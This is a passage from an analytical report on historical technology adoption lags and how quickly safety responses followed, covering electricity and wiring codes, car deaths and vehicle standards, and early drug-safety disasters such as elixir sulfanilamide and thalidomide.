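Recent technologies have also had less time to show long lags. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they required more than ten annual observations for each country. A country therefore had to have internet users by 1993 to be included, and because they date the internet from 1983, no lag longer than ten years could appear. This problem hardly affects older inventions such as steamships, railways and telephones, which the data follow for a century or more. The decline in lags among those technologies is better evidence that delays were already shrinking.

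Some new technologies still spread slowly. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that nuclear power took 20 years to reach 1% of its market in France, and that direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took six decades. The report's opening chapter, *How do new technologies diffuse?*, attributes the slow start of electric vehicles to the need for charging points and grid capacity, and to late government incentives. Chatbots needed no comparable new network because the internet already existed. The date of an invention therefore doesn't reliably predict how fast it will spread unless we also know what people must build before they can use it.

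### Rebuilding the factory for electricity

The electrification of American factories is the best-known case of a technology that was slow to have an effect because other things had to change first. The economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. His paper *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. A commercial power station opened in New York in 1882, but electricity made little difference to manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, about 40 years later.

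A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network's retelling of David's argument, owners built their factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, even if workers had to carry materials back and forth between stages of production.

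Many factory owners first used electricity to turn the old shafts, which was called group drive. This saved some energy but left the building and the flow of work as they were. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

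*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, while moving materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Even a large saving on power was therefore a small saving overall. With wires in place of shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of production and employ fewer people to carry things. They could also stop one part of the factory for repairs while the rest kept running. But getting these benefits meant redesigning the factory, and an owner with a working steam engine and a building designed around it had good reason to put that off.

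Damron also collected reports from individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. Those that switched to electricity raised their output and productivity compared with those that didn't, so a lack of benefit cannot explain why so many waited. Money and location were among the obstacles. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, who probably found it harder to raise the money. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach much further.

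None of these obstacles had much to do with safety, and the delay they caused could be dangerous. Damron notes that electric lighting was cleaner and safer than the gas lighting it replaced, so factories that electrified late kept the hazards of gas lighting for longer.

The 40 years before productivity rose also overstate how long workers avoided electricity's dangers. A factory with group drive had motors and live wires even if its owner gained little from them. People can be exposed to a technology's dangers well before the economy gets most of its benefits.

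### Time to adapt within one country

An adoption lag ends when a country starts using a technology and its people can begin learning from their own use. Before then, they can learn only by waiting, or from other countries. Going by the dates in the ship example, Nigeria could draw on nearly 150 years of American experience with powered merchant ships, while the United States had no such example to follow. The 25-year American lag came before general use, so it doesn't show how quickly the ships spread afterwards.

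A long average lag therefore mainly measures the advantage of late adopters, who may be able to buy a corrected version. Late adopters lose some of that advantage as lags shrink. If every country adopts a technology within a few years, its early faults reach all of them at about the same time, and none has long to watch what happens elsewhere.

The first country to adopt a technology depends for its safety on how slowly the technology spreads at home. There is less evidence on this, but American factories can be compared with the logistic example in the previous section. Damron puts electricity's share of manufacturing power at just under 10% in 1900 and almost 80% in 1930. On a logistic curve, the share would take about 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If someone had noticed a fault when the share was 1%, and correcting it had taken ten years, electricity would still have supplied only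 about 3% of factory power by then.

Electricity spread faster in North Carolina's cotton industry, where the share of textile mills using it rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. That implies a climb from 10% to 90% in about 20 years. On the same assumptions, a correction would have arrived when 8% of mills used electricity. The two figures measure different things, because a mill counted as electric even if it still got some of its power from steam or water. Many mills were also new, so their owners had no old shafts to replace.

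Electricity and cars reached people at different times, so some had longer to prepare than others. Only 10% of American farms had electricity in 1930, when it already supplied most factory power. In the WIPO estimates for cars, the fastest tenth of countries had adoption lags of 12 years or less, while the slowest tenth had lags of 66 years or more.

WIPO cites a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical household products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In mid-century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved, and microwave ovens and personal computers spread about twice as fast as washing machines and refrigerators had. Van den Bulte attributed the change to higher incomes, low unemployment, changes in where and how people lived, and the products themselves. Some products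 could use existing infrastructure, as televisions used broadcast networks.

Suppose, as a rough reading of these figures, that the older products took ten years to go from 10% to 90% of households and the newer ones took five. If correcting a fault again took ten years, about 45% of households would have the older product by the time the fault was fixed, and almost 99% would have the newer one. Few of these appliances were very dangerous, and manufacturers could often correct a fault in much less than ten years. But a society that relied on slow adoption for safety, and took as long as before to respond, would have lost most of that protection by the 1980s.

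Deliberate policy can also slow adoption. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Once American farmers could plant genetically modified cotton, it covered 80% of the country's cotton land in about ten years. South Africa reached the same share in five, partly because it had streamlined its approval process. Nearly all the delay came before farmers could plant the crop, so regulators had time for tests but farmers had little time to learn from small-scale use. Adding the two periods gives more than 25 years from discovery to general use in the United States, but the country had only about ten of those years to find faults that only farming could reveal.

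## Electricity: early accidents, insurers and wiring codes

New Yorkers lived under electric wires for years before many of them had electricity at home. In 1880 the Brush Electric Light Company opened a station to power arc lights, which were very bright electric lamps. By 1886 the city's streets had more than 1,500 arc lights, according to a City University of New York history of the city. High-voltage wires ran overhead among telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm lines. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, so many of the people in danger were linemen and passers-by who had not chosen to use electricity. The share of homes with electric light therefore understates how many people early electrical faults could harm.

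### Deaths from overhead wires

The early death counts are small and unreliable. In a letter to Thomas Edison of October 22nd, 1889, Harold Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought his list covered little more than half of the total, because companies had hushed up accidents. But Brown was campaigning against alternating current, the rival of the direct current that Edison sold, so he had a motive for finding many deaths. The *Auckland Star*'s *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reported an official list of 116 deaths across the United States in nine years, including 25 in New York City within two years. It also reported that experts guessed the total was 200, and that the *Electrician*, a trade journal, had complained that interested parties exaggerated the danger. Even 200 deaths over nine years would be about 22 a year in a country of some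 60 million people.

But the deaths were very public. After every accident, newspapers called for companies to bury the wires, and Brown wrote to the *New York Post* after a boy died from touching a stray telegraph wire on East Broadway. New York law already required companies to bury their wires when a blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles all over the city. The companies resisted, and Brush threatened to leave if it had to comply. Then, on October 8, 1889, a live wire killed a lineman, Charles Erdmann. Three days later, thousands of people watched the burning body of another lineman, John Feeks, hang in the wires for more than an hour.

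Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the companies to shut off their high-voltage arc lights, as History News Network recounts. The courts refused further injunctions against removing the poles. Over the next few years, according to CUNY, all the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground.

People had noticed this harm quickly and knew a remedy, since Edison's Pearl Street station had been sending its current underground since 1882. The delay came mostly from the companies' resistance to the law. The slow spread of electricity kept deaths down during those years but did not make anyone act sooner.

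Competitors also used the alarm to promote the corrections that suited them. In *Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison cited nearly one hundred deaths as proof that high-voltage currents were dangerous, and he wanted to prohibit alternating current. New York's health department recommended limiting it to 260 volts, according to a letter Brown wrote that November. That limit would have removed the main advantage of alternating current, which is that transformers can raise its voltage to carry power cheaply over long distances. Burying the wires protected people in the street while preserving that advantage.

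### Why fire rules came before shock rules

Electrical fires got a faster response than electric shocks. In 1881, a year after Brush opened its station, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued rules for electrical installations. British electrical engineers published their own fire rules in 1882. American insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that followed the rules, which gave owners a reason to comply before any law required it.

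William Henry Merrill inspected electrical equipment for fire risks at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where President Grover Cleveland lit 100,000 bulbs with one switch. In 1894 Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and it published a list of approved devices in 1898. Insurers, engineers and other groups had agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a common set of rules for wiring buildings, in 1897. About 3% of American homes had electric light at that point, so almost all the country's household wiring had yet to be installed.

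A fire insurer loses money when an insured building burns down, and with thousands of policies it can see which kinds of wiring burn most often. Nobody had the same financial interest in preventing shocks to linemen and pedestrians. The Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) describes the result. City inspectors paid far more attention to fires than to accidents because they had long had a fire code but no adequate accident code.

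The Bureau, a federal agency, began studying electrical accidents in 1913 and issued a trial edition of the National Electrical Safety Code in November 1916. Despite its similar name, this was a separate code, meant to protect the public and electrical workers from injury. It covered power stations, overhead and underground lines, factory equipment and working practices. Probably about a quarter of American homes had electricity by then. The trial edition came 27 years after Feeks's death, whereas insurers had issued their first fire rules a year after the first arc-lighting station opened.

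To show why the code was necessary, the Bureau described 100 accidents from 1913, half of them to electrical workers and half to members of the public. One man died when he used a telephone whose line had touched a power line, and the doctor who came to help died using the same telephone. Another man died while moving a broken wire away from some children, reportedly ten days after someone had told the electric company that it was down. The Bureau chose these cases as typical, so they illustrate how people were dying but can't be used to estimate the number of deaths.

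By 1918 insurers had a reason to prevent shocks too. Several states' workers' compensation laws had made employers pay for injuries that workers and their families had often paid for themselves. Casualty insurers, who cover injuries, charged employers more for missing safeguards. They used the new code as their standard, as did the National Workmen's Compensation Service Bureau, which helped set these rates.

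The Bureau also wanted the code to remain easy to correct. It circulated drafts for more than two years, issued the result for trial and criticism, and advised states to adopt it by administrative order rather than statute so that they could update it. Some states were slow to adopt the code because they already had electrical laws, and they kept those less adequate rules.

Rules did not eliminate electrical fires either. *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reports that around 1990 American homes had about 160,000 electrical fires a year, which killed some 900 people annually. ULSE gives more recent averages of 46,700 fires and 390 deaths, but the two sources may not count the same kinds of fire.

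### The ground-fault interrupter

Fuses and circuit breakers mainly prevent fires, as the CPSC explains in *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution*. They cut the power when the current is large enough to overheat the wiring, typically 15 amperes or more in an American home. About a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill, so someone who touches a faulty appliance can die without the fuse blowing.

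A ground-fault circuit interrupter compares the current flowing out on one wire with the current returning on the other. If less returns, the missing current may be flowing through a person into the ground, so the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second. The National Electrical Code, which by then covered shocks as well as fires, required interrupters for outdoor sockets in 1971, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978 and kitchen counters near a sink in 1987. Nearly every American home already had electricity by the 1950s, so the first of these rules came roughly two decades too late to benefit from slow adoption.

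The table shows deaths from electric shock in the United States. The figures up to 2005 and the numbers of homes come from the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), which promotes electrical safety. The last two death totals are official figures from *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023).

| Year | Deaths | Homes with interrupters (millions) |
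|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1,048 | – |
| 1975 | 1,224 | 13 |
| 1985 | 810 | 28 |
| 1995 | 560 | 42 |
| 2005 | 394 | 58 |
| 2015 | 226 | 68 |
| 2020 | 281 | 75 |

From 1968 to 1978, electricity killed between about 1,000 and 1,200 Americans a year. The 1975 rate was 5.7 deaths per million people, compared with 0.7 per million in 1888 on Brown's count. Electricity had become much safer to use, but so many more people used it, for so many more things, that the average American was more likely to die from it. By 2020 the rate had fallen to about 0.85 per million, close to the 1888 figure, although by then almost everyone used electricity every day.

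Deaths fell even faster relative to electricity use. Deerwester (2022) reports in a trade magazine that American homes used 0.7 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1978 and 1.5 trillion in 2020. Dividing all electrocutions by home use gives about 1.4 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 and 0.19 in 2020, a fall of 87%. The measure is rough because many of the deaths happened at work or on power lines.

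Deerwester credits interrupters with too much of the improvement by suggesting that deaths might have risen as much as sevenfold without them. Annual deaths fell from 1,224 in 1975 to 281 in 2020. Those involving consumer products fell from 562 to about 90, and the others fell from 662 to about 191, so each group fell by about 470. Interrupters in homes can explain little of the fall in the other deaths, which include those at work and from direct contact with power lines.

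Part of the fall in the first group also comes from a change in how officials counted. In the early 2000s the CPSC narrowed its definition of a death associated with a consumer product, and its estimates dropped from about 170 a year to 60. ESFI's claim of a 95% fall in such deaths includes this change, so the totals for all electrocutions are a better guide.

Interrupters took decades to reach most homes because the code required them mainly in new construction. ESFI cites CPSC estimates that as many as 43 million American homes may still have none, and that proper protection could prevent 47% of the remaining deaths.

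New uses of an old technology can also bring new dangers. Fractal wood burning is a craft that uses high voltage to burn patterns into wood. Hanway and colleagues found no deaths from it in the reports for 2011 to 2015, but in 2018, 2019 and 2020 it was the most frequent product category in the deaths reported to the CPSC. Hobbyists often took parts from microwave ovens to produce the voltage.

### Would faster adoption have changed the result?

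Electrical accidents were unusually easy to learn from. A fatal shock kills at once, usually beside the wire that caused it, and an investigator can often trace that wire to its owner. Fires destroy some of the evidence, but they damage insured property, which gives insurers a reason to investigate. New York could also do without electric street lighting in 1889 because it still had gas lighting. A city that ran its lifts, refrigerators and water pumps on electricity could not have switched off the supply so easily.

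Faster adoption would probably have mattered most for fires. If most American homes had been lit by electricity by 1897, electricians would have wired them before the first national code was published that year, and many owners would have had to rewire or live with the risk. Local insurers' rules, which existed from 1881, would have prevented some of this. But those rules were early attempts, and the national code drew on 16 more years of experience.

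The effect on the overhead wires is less clear. More wires in more cities would have killed more people before companies moved the wires underground. More deaths might also have led to earlier action, although the spectacle of Feeks's death did more to turn opinion in New York than the number of deaths did.

Slow adoption reduced the number of years in which people used electricity at home without an interrupter to protect them from shocks, but use still spread before the device was ready. Even adoption at half the speed might not have prevented this, since homes would have had to go without electricity until the 1970s. Interrupters also depended on sensitive, affordable electronics, which came from progress in another field, so more accidents in 1900 would not have produced them.

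### India: late electrification with codes available

Countries that adopted electricity late could copy American or British rules from the start. If slow adoption helped mainly by providing knowledge of the hazards, these countries should have had low death rates. India is a useful test because its government announced only in 2018 that it had connected its last villages.

India recorded 6,987 deaths from electrocution in 2005, according to the Central Bureau of Health Intelligence, and 13,835 in 2023, according to the official report *Accidental Deaths & Suicides in India 2023*. A summary of the next year's report by Vision IAS, an exam-coaching company, implies about 15,600 in 2024. Zee News' *30 people are killed by electrocution in India every day* gives an official figure of 13,446 for 2020. That is 9.9 deaths per million people, based on the official population estimate for that year,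 which is about 12 times the American rate in 2020 and well above the American rate in 1975. Indians use far less electricity per person than Americans.

India's death rate from electrical accidents has risen since 2009, according to *Steady rise in electricity-related fatality rates in India* (Sheth, Gupta and Nhalur, 2025). Some of the increase may reflect more connections, heavier use or better records, and American deaths per person also rose as electricity spread. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that India's safety rules are failing. The high level of deaths is harder to explain by these factors.

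The Bureau of Standards would have found these accidents familiar in 1913. Using official data, Sheth and colleagues attribute 35% of recent accidents to accidental contact with live wires, 15% to neglect of safety measures or poor supervision, and 9% to power lines that snapped. At the distribution companies they examined, more than 90% of the victims were members of the public. In *Electricity Good Bad and Dangerous*, Nhalur and Gupta describe power lines hanging low over wheat fields, where people can touch them or a line can break and fall.

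In 2025, an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in a written answer that national safety regulations issued in 2023 cover electrical installations. Yet Sheth and colleagues report that average death rates from electrical accidents range from 2 per million people in some states to 26 in others. Such variation under the same national regulations points to differences in enforcement, maintenance, money and how people use electricity.

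Bescom, which supplies Bengaluru and nearby districts, said it had corrected 39,024 dangerous spots on its network between April and September 2024 but had 17,463 left, according to the Deccan Herald's *Shocking statistics 118 deaths in 6 months due to electrical mishaps*. Officials said that most of the deaths from electrical accidents occurred in rural areas and blamed farmers who did their own electrical work or tapped the supply illegally. Bescom had identified the remaining spots and didn't need more accidents to find them, but it needed workers and money to repair them, and the farmers needed a safe supply they could afford.

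## Cars: the long gap between road deaths and safety rules

Cars, like India's low-hanging power lines, were an obvious hazard that people took a long time to correct. The United States had 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900 and did not reach one for every ten people until 1922. Road deaths rose in every year but one between 1900 and 1937. The first federal safety standards for vehicles took effect in 1968, 46 years after ownership reached one in ten. By then, about 1.6 million people had died on American roads.

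### Three measures of road deaths

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives deaths and miles driven for every year. The table adds deaths per person, calculated from census population estimates, and a 2025 figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards.

| Year | Deaths | Per 100,000 people | Per 100 million miles |
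|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 1.3 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 12.2 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 29.4 | 14.00 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 19.8 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 25.9 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 26.5 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 10.3 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 11.5 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 10.7 | 1.10 |

Deaths per mile driven peaked in 1909, deaths per person in 1937 and total deaths in 1972. Deaths per person equal deaths per mile multiplied by the miles driven per person, so they can rise even as driving a given distance becomes safer. Between 1921 and 1937, deaths per mile fell by 42%, but driving rose from about 500 miles per person to 2,100. The average American's risk of dying on the road therefore more than doubled, and total deaths in 1937 were the highest yet.

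Total deaths and deaths per person test the slow-adoption explanation better than deaths per mile, because the explanation is about how many people a technology harms before someone corrects it. Deaths per mile show whether people were learning to drive, build cars and lay out roads more safely.

The earliest rates are rough. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated the miles driven before 1923, so the official rates for earlier years rest on later reconstructions. The Council's rate for 1923 is 18.65, compared with 21.02 in the official series. The long decline is much larger than such differences, but the 1909 peak might not be real. All these figures cover only crashes, not slower harms such as lead poisoning from petrol.

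Progress has been slow recently. The death rate rose from 1.15 per 100 million miles in 2009 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic. Deaths then fell for 15 quarters in a row, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026, an estimated 16,750 people died, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Changes in vehicles can also add to the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs.

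### From licences to vehicle standards

State and city governments started to respond within a few years of the first deaths, but they regulated drivers and roads long before anyone regulated the design of cars.

| Year | Response | Deaths that year | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Massachusetts and Missouri require driving licences | 117 | 25.43 |
| 1914 | Cleveland installs an electric traffic signal | 4,468 | 31.78 |
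| 1939 | Indiana sets a blood-alcohol limit for drivers | 30,895 | 10.83 |
| 1956 | Congress funds the Interstate highways | 37,965 | 6.05 |
| 1965 | Ralph Nader publishes *Unsafe at Any Speed* | 47,089 | 5.30 |
| 1966 | Congress passes the vehicle safety act | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1968 | The first federal vehicle standards take effect | 53,763 | 5.29 |
| 1984 | New York requires people to wear seat belts | 44,377 | 2.58 |

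Many of these measures spread slowly. South Dakota did not license drivers until 1954, half a century after Massachusetts. Interstates separate opposing traffic and have no level crossings, but they took decades to build. New York banned drunk driving in 1910, but enforcement became much stricter only in the 1980s, after Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving because a drunk driver had killed her daughter.

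The response lag for vehicle design, which ended in 1968, is 68 years if measured from 1900, 46 years from 1922, and 39 years from 1929, when the country had nearly one vehicle per household. Americans drove 15 times as many miles in 1968 as in 1922, so driving doubled about every 12 years. That growth was slow, but the 46-year lag was long enough for almost four doublings.

Crash deaths are immediate and easy to trace, but safety rules came slowly, partly because police and safety campaigners usually blamed the driver. A driver's mistake might explain why a car hit a tree, but whether the driver died could depend on a rigid steering column or a door that flew open. Nader, a lawyer, argued that manufacturers could build cars in which people survived such mistakes. By then some of the remedies were already on sale, including the three-point seat belt that Volvo introduced in 1959.

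Congress acted ten months after Nader's book came out. Annual road deaths had risen by 40% since 1961, and deaths per mile driven had risen too. The president of General Motors had apologised at a televised Senate hearing after the company hired detectives to investigate Nader. As in New York in 1889, years of deaths had not led to a correction, and a public scandal helped to bring one about.

The standards still depended on drivers' behavior. Manufacturers had to fit seat belts, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. New Hampshire still does not require adults to wear them.

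NHTSA estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. About 2.2 million people died on the roads in those years. At the 1967 death rate per mile, the same amount of driving would have killed about 6.3 million. By NHTSA's estimate, the standards account for roughly a fifth of the difference. The rest came from changes such as better roads, less drunk driving and better emergency medicine, although the categories overlap, since seat belts fitted under the standards only save people who wear them.

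### Did drivers cancel out the standards?

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). The rules he studied required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and penetration-resistant windscreens (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). He argued that drivers accept a certain amount of risk in exchange for benefits such as a quicker journey, so they drive more dangerously when a crash becomes less likely to kill them. By his account, fewer people inside cars die in each crash, but there are more crashes, and more pedestrians and cyclists die.

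The falling death rate per mile does not refute this, because the rate had been falling for decades before 1966. Peltzman asked whether deaths fell below the level that earlier trends predicted. His data ended in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the standards, so the standards had not yet had their full effect.

Later researchers mostly rejected a full offset but disagreed about a partial one. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains were much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data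 and found that the rules appeared to have reduced deaths considerably, with little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated a sizeable offset, but imprecisely.

National totals are poor evidence on this question because many other things change in the same years. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found some offset but used aggregate data. They instead followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. That result supports Peltzman for those two devices but does not extend to the 1960s standards. Drivers may well respond more to better brakes, which they can feel on every journey, than to a steering column that matters only in a crash.

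Even a partial offset weakens the slow-adoption explanation, because it means a correction can lose some of its effect once people get used to it. It can also shift harm to people who never chose to use the technology.

### Smeed's law and learning from use

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed published a formula that seemed to show road users learning as cars spread. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries. The formula, as Koren and Borsos, in *GDP, vehicle ownership and fatality rate*, write it out, is:

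*D* = 0.0003 (*NP*²)^(1/3)

Here *D* is the number of road deaths in a year, *N* the number of registered vehicles and *P* the population. Dividing by *N* gives deaths per vehicle, and dividing by *P* gives deaths per person:

*D*/*N* = 0.0003 (*N*/*P*)^(−2/3)

*D*/*P* = 0.0003 (*N*/*P*)^(1/3)

If the number of vehicles per person doubles, deaths per vehicle fall by 37% but deaths per person rise by 26%. An eightfold increase cuts deaths per vehicle to a quarter and doubles deaths per person.

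The fall in deaths per vehicle could reflect learning by doing, but there are simpler possible explanations. As ownership grows, more travellers are inside vehicles and fewer are on foot, where a collision is more likely to kill them. A household's second car also adds less driving than its first. Smeed derived the formula from data on 20 countries in 1938, so it does not show how deaths changed within any country over time. In *Predictive models of road accident fatalities*, Broughton complained that some authors had "glorified" this relation by calling it a law.

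For the United States, the formula gives about 14,900 deaths in 1921 (the actual number was 13,253), 46,100 in 1966 (actual 50,894) and 97,600 in 2024 (actual 39,254). It was fairly accurate for half a century but then gave numbers that were far too high, because after 1972 deaths fell while the number of vehicles kept growing. Something more effective was added to whatever had lowered deaths per vehicle until then.

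If the formula held everywhere, the speed of adoption would make little difference to the number of road deaths. Suppose one country goes steadily from one vehicle per ten people to one per two over 40 years, and another does so in ten years and then stays at that level for 30. After 40 years, the slow country would have lost about 790 people per 100,000 and the fast one about 910, or 16% more. The gap is small because deaths per person rise only with the cube root of vehicles per person. Slow adoption would protect people much better if safety improved over time regardless of the number of vehicles.

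### Countries that adopted cars quickly

Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied road deaths in up to 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. They split deaths per person into vehicles per person times deaths per vehicle. In poorer countries, vehicle ownership grows faster than deaths per vehicle fall, so deaths per person rise with income. In their preferred model, which allows a different trend for each region, deaths per person start to fall when income per person reaches about $8,600 in 1985 international dollars, a little below British income in 1974. With one common trend, they start to fall at about $6,100.

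In their model, as Indian income rises from $1,200 to $4,400, deaths per 100,000 vehicles fall from 360 to 120. But the number of vehicles per person more than triples, so deaths per person still rise.

*National road casualties and economic development*, a study of 41 countries, found that above a certain income, further growth reduced road deaths but not crashes or injuries. The results suggest that much of the improvement comes from better vehicles and medical care, which help people survive crashes, and less of it from drivers learning to avoid them.

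Late adopters of cars, like late adopters of electricity, could copy rules and designs that Americans had taken decades to develop. But Kopits and Cropper found little sign in the developing world that this offset the danger of fast growth. In many of these countries, above all in India and Latin America, road deaths per person grew faster than rising income could explain.

Vehicle ownership grew quickly in South Korea, and the death toll was high. The number of vehicles, excluding motorcycles, roughly quadrupled between 1985 and 1991, to about one for every ten people. About 13,400 people died on Korean roads in 1991, or 31 per 100,000. The United States had the same level of ownership in 1921, when its death rate was 12 per 100,000, and its rate peaked at 29 in 1937. Korea's rate may have been higher partly because each vehicle covered more miles, since many were buses, lorries and taxis.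 But Korea then reduced deaths faster. Its annual number of road deaths fell by about 80% over the next three decades, whereas the American number fell by 39% in the four decades after it peaked.

In Japan, car ownership grew mainly in the 1960s, 40 years later than in the United States, but road deaths peaked in 1970, two years before the American peak. Japan had halved its road deaths by 1980. Annual deaths peaked between 1965 and 1974 in 20 of 26 industrialised countries, although they had adopted cars at very different times. If each country had learned mainly from its own accidents, deaths in the United States should have peaked decades before those in Japan. The shared timing suggests that knowledge and political pressure spread between countries, so that countries benefited from waiting as well as from their own use of cars.

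The 1973 oil crisis complicates this reading for the countries where road deaths peaked just before it. In 1974, Americans drove only 2% less but road deaths fell by 16%, partly because Congress had lowered speed limits to save fuel. But deaths stayed below their 1972 level after the fuel shortage ended.

China's figures are harder to interpret. Kopits and Cropper report that road deaths per person rose by 243% between 1975 and 1998, but the official rate began to fall after 2002, while the number of cars was still growing very quickly. They also cite evidence that actual deaths in 1994 were 42% higher than the official count. The fall may show that China, a fast adopter, made good use of rules developed elsewhere, but a change in reporting could account for part of either trend.

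Evidence from these countries suggests that fast adoption can increase deaths at first, and that knowledge borrowed from elsewhere can then shorten the response if governments build safer roads and enforce the rules.

### What slow adoption gained

Slow adoption did mean that most American driving took place after driving had become much safer. At the 1922 rate of deaths per mile, the driving done in 1968 would have killed about 223,000 people. The actual number was 53,763. This comparison overstates the benefit of slow adoption, because some of the fall in the rate came from the growth in driving itself, as Smeed's formula implies, and would also have happened if driving had grown faster.

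Slow adoption did not keep the harm from cars small until safety rules arrived. About 90,000 Americans died on the roads from 1900 to 1921, and another 1.5 million from 1922 to 1967. By the time Congress acted, the country had nearly one vehicle for every two people, and the average American had built a working life around cars, so giving them up was no longer realistic.

NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety standards reduced deaths by about 28% between 1968 and 2019. If earlier regulation had achieved the same reduction from 1922 to 1967, it would have saved about 415,000 lives. This figure is probably too high, since nobody in 1922 could have built an airbag, and drivers might have refused to wear seat belts, as most did in the 1970s. But seat belts required no new science, and some pilots were already wearing them in the First World War.

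## Medicines: slow release enforced by law

A new medicine can spread much faster than cars or electricity did, because nobody has to build roads or power lines before patients can take a pill. The main delay comes from the law, which usually requires a company to test a new drug on a small number of people before selling it to everyone else. Congress built most of the American system in 1938 and 1962, each time after companies had rushed a harmful drug onto the market.

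### Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet or powder. Such drugs became famous in 1936, when newspapers reported that one had cured President Franklin Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid.

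According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, because the law did not require a safety test. It sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

On October 11, the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients had died after taking the elixir. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths on October 14 and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to tracking down the elixir. They checked thousands of order slips, questioned the company's 200 salesmen and looked for patients whom pharmacists had recorded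 only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old" or "Mrs. Jackson (no address)". They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Those six gallons killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. If patients had drunk the whole supply with the same result, about 4,300 would have died. The number stayed down because the victims' kidneys failed within weeks, they had all taken a product with the same name, and inspectors could still find most of the bottles. Slow adoption was not the reason, since the elixir had already killed people from Virginia to California. The FDA was also lucky that the company called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

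Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed this before anyone died. Congress had been considering a stricter drug law for years, but the bill had stalled. The deaths hastened its passage, and from 1938 companies had to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the FDA before selling it.

### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

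The West German company Chemie Grünenthal was selling thalidomide as a sedative by the end of 1957. It quickly became the most popular sleeping pill in Europe, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that companies sold it in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples to hand out. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, many of whom had shortened or missing arms. The true number is probably higher, because many affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

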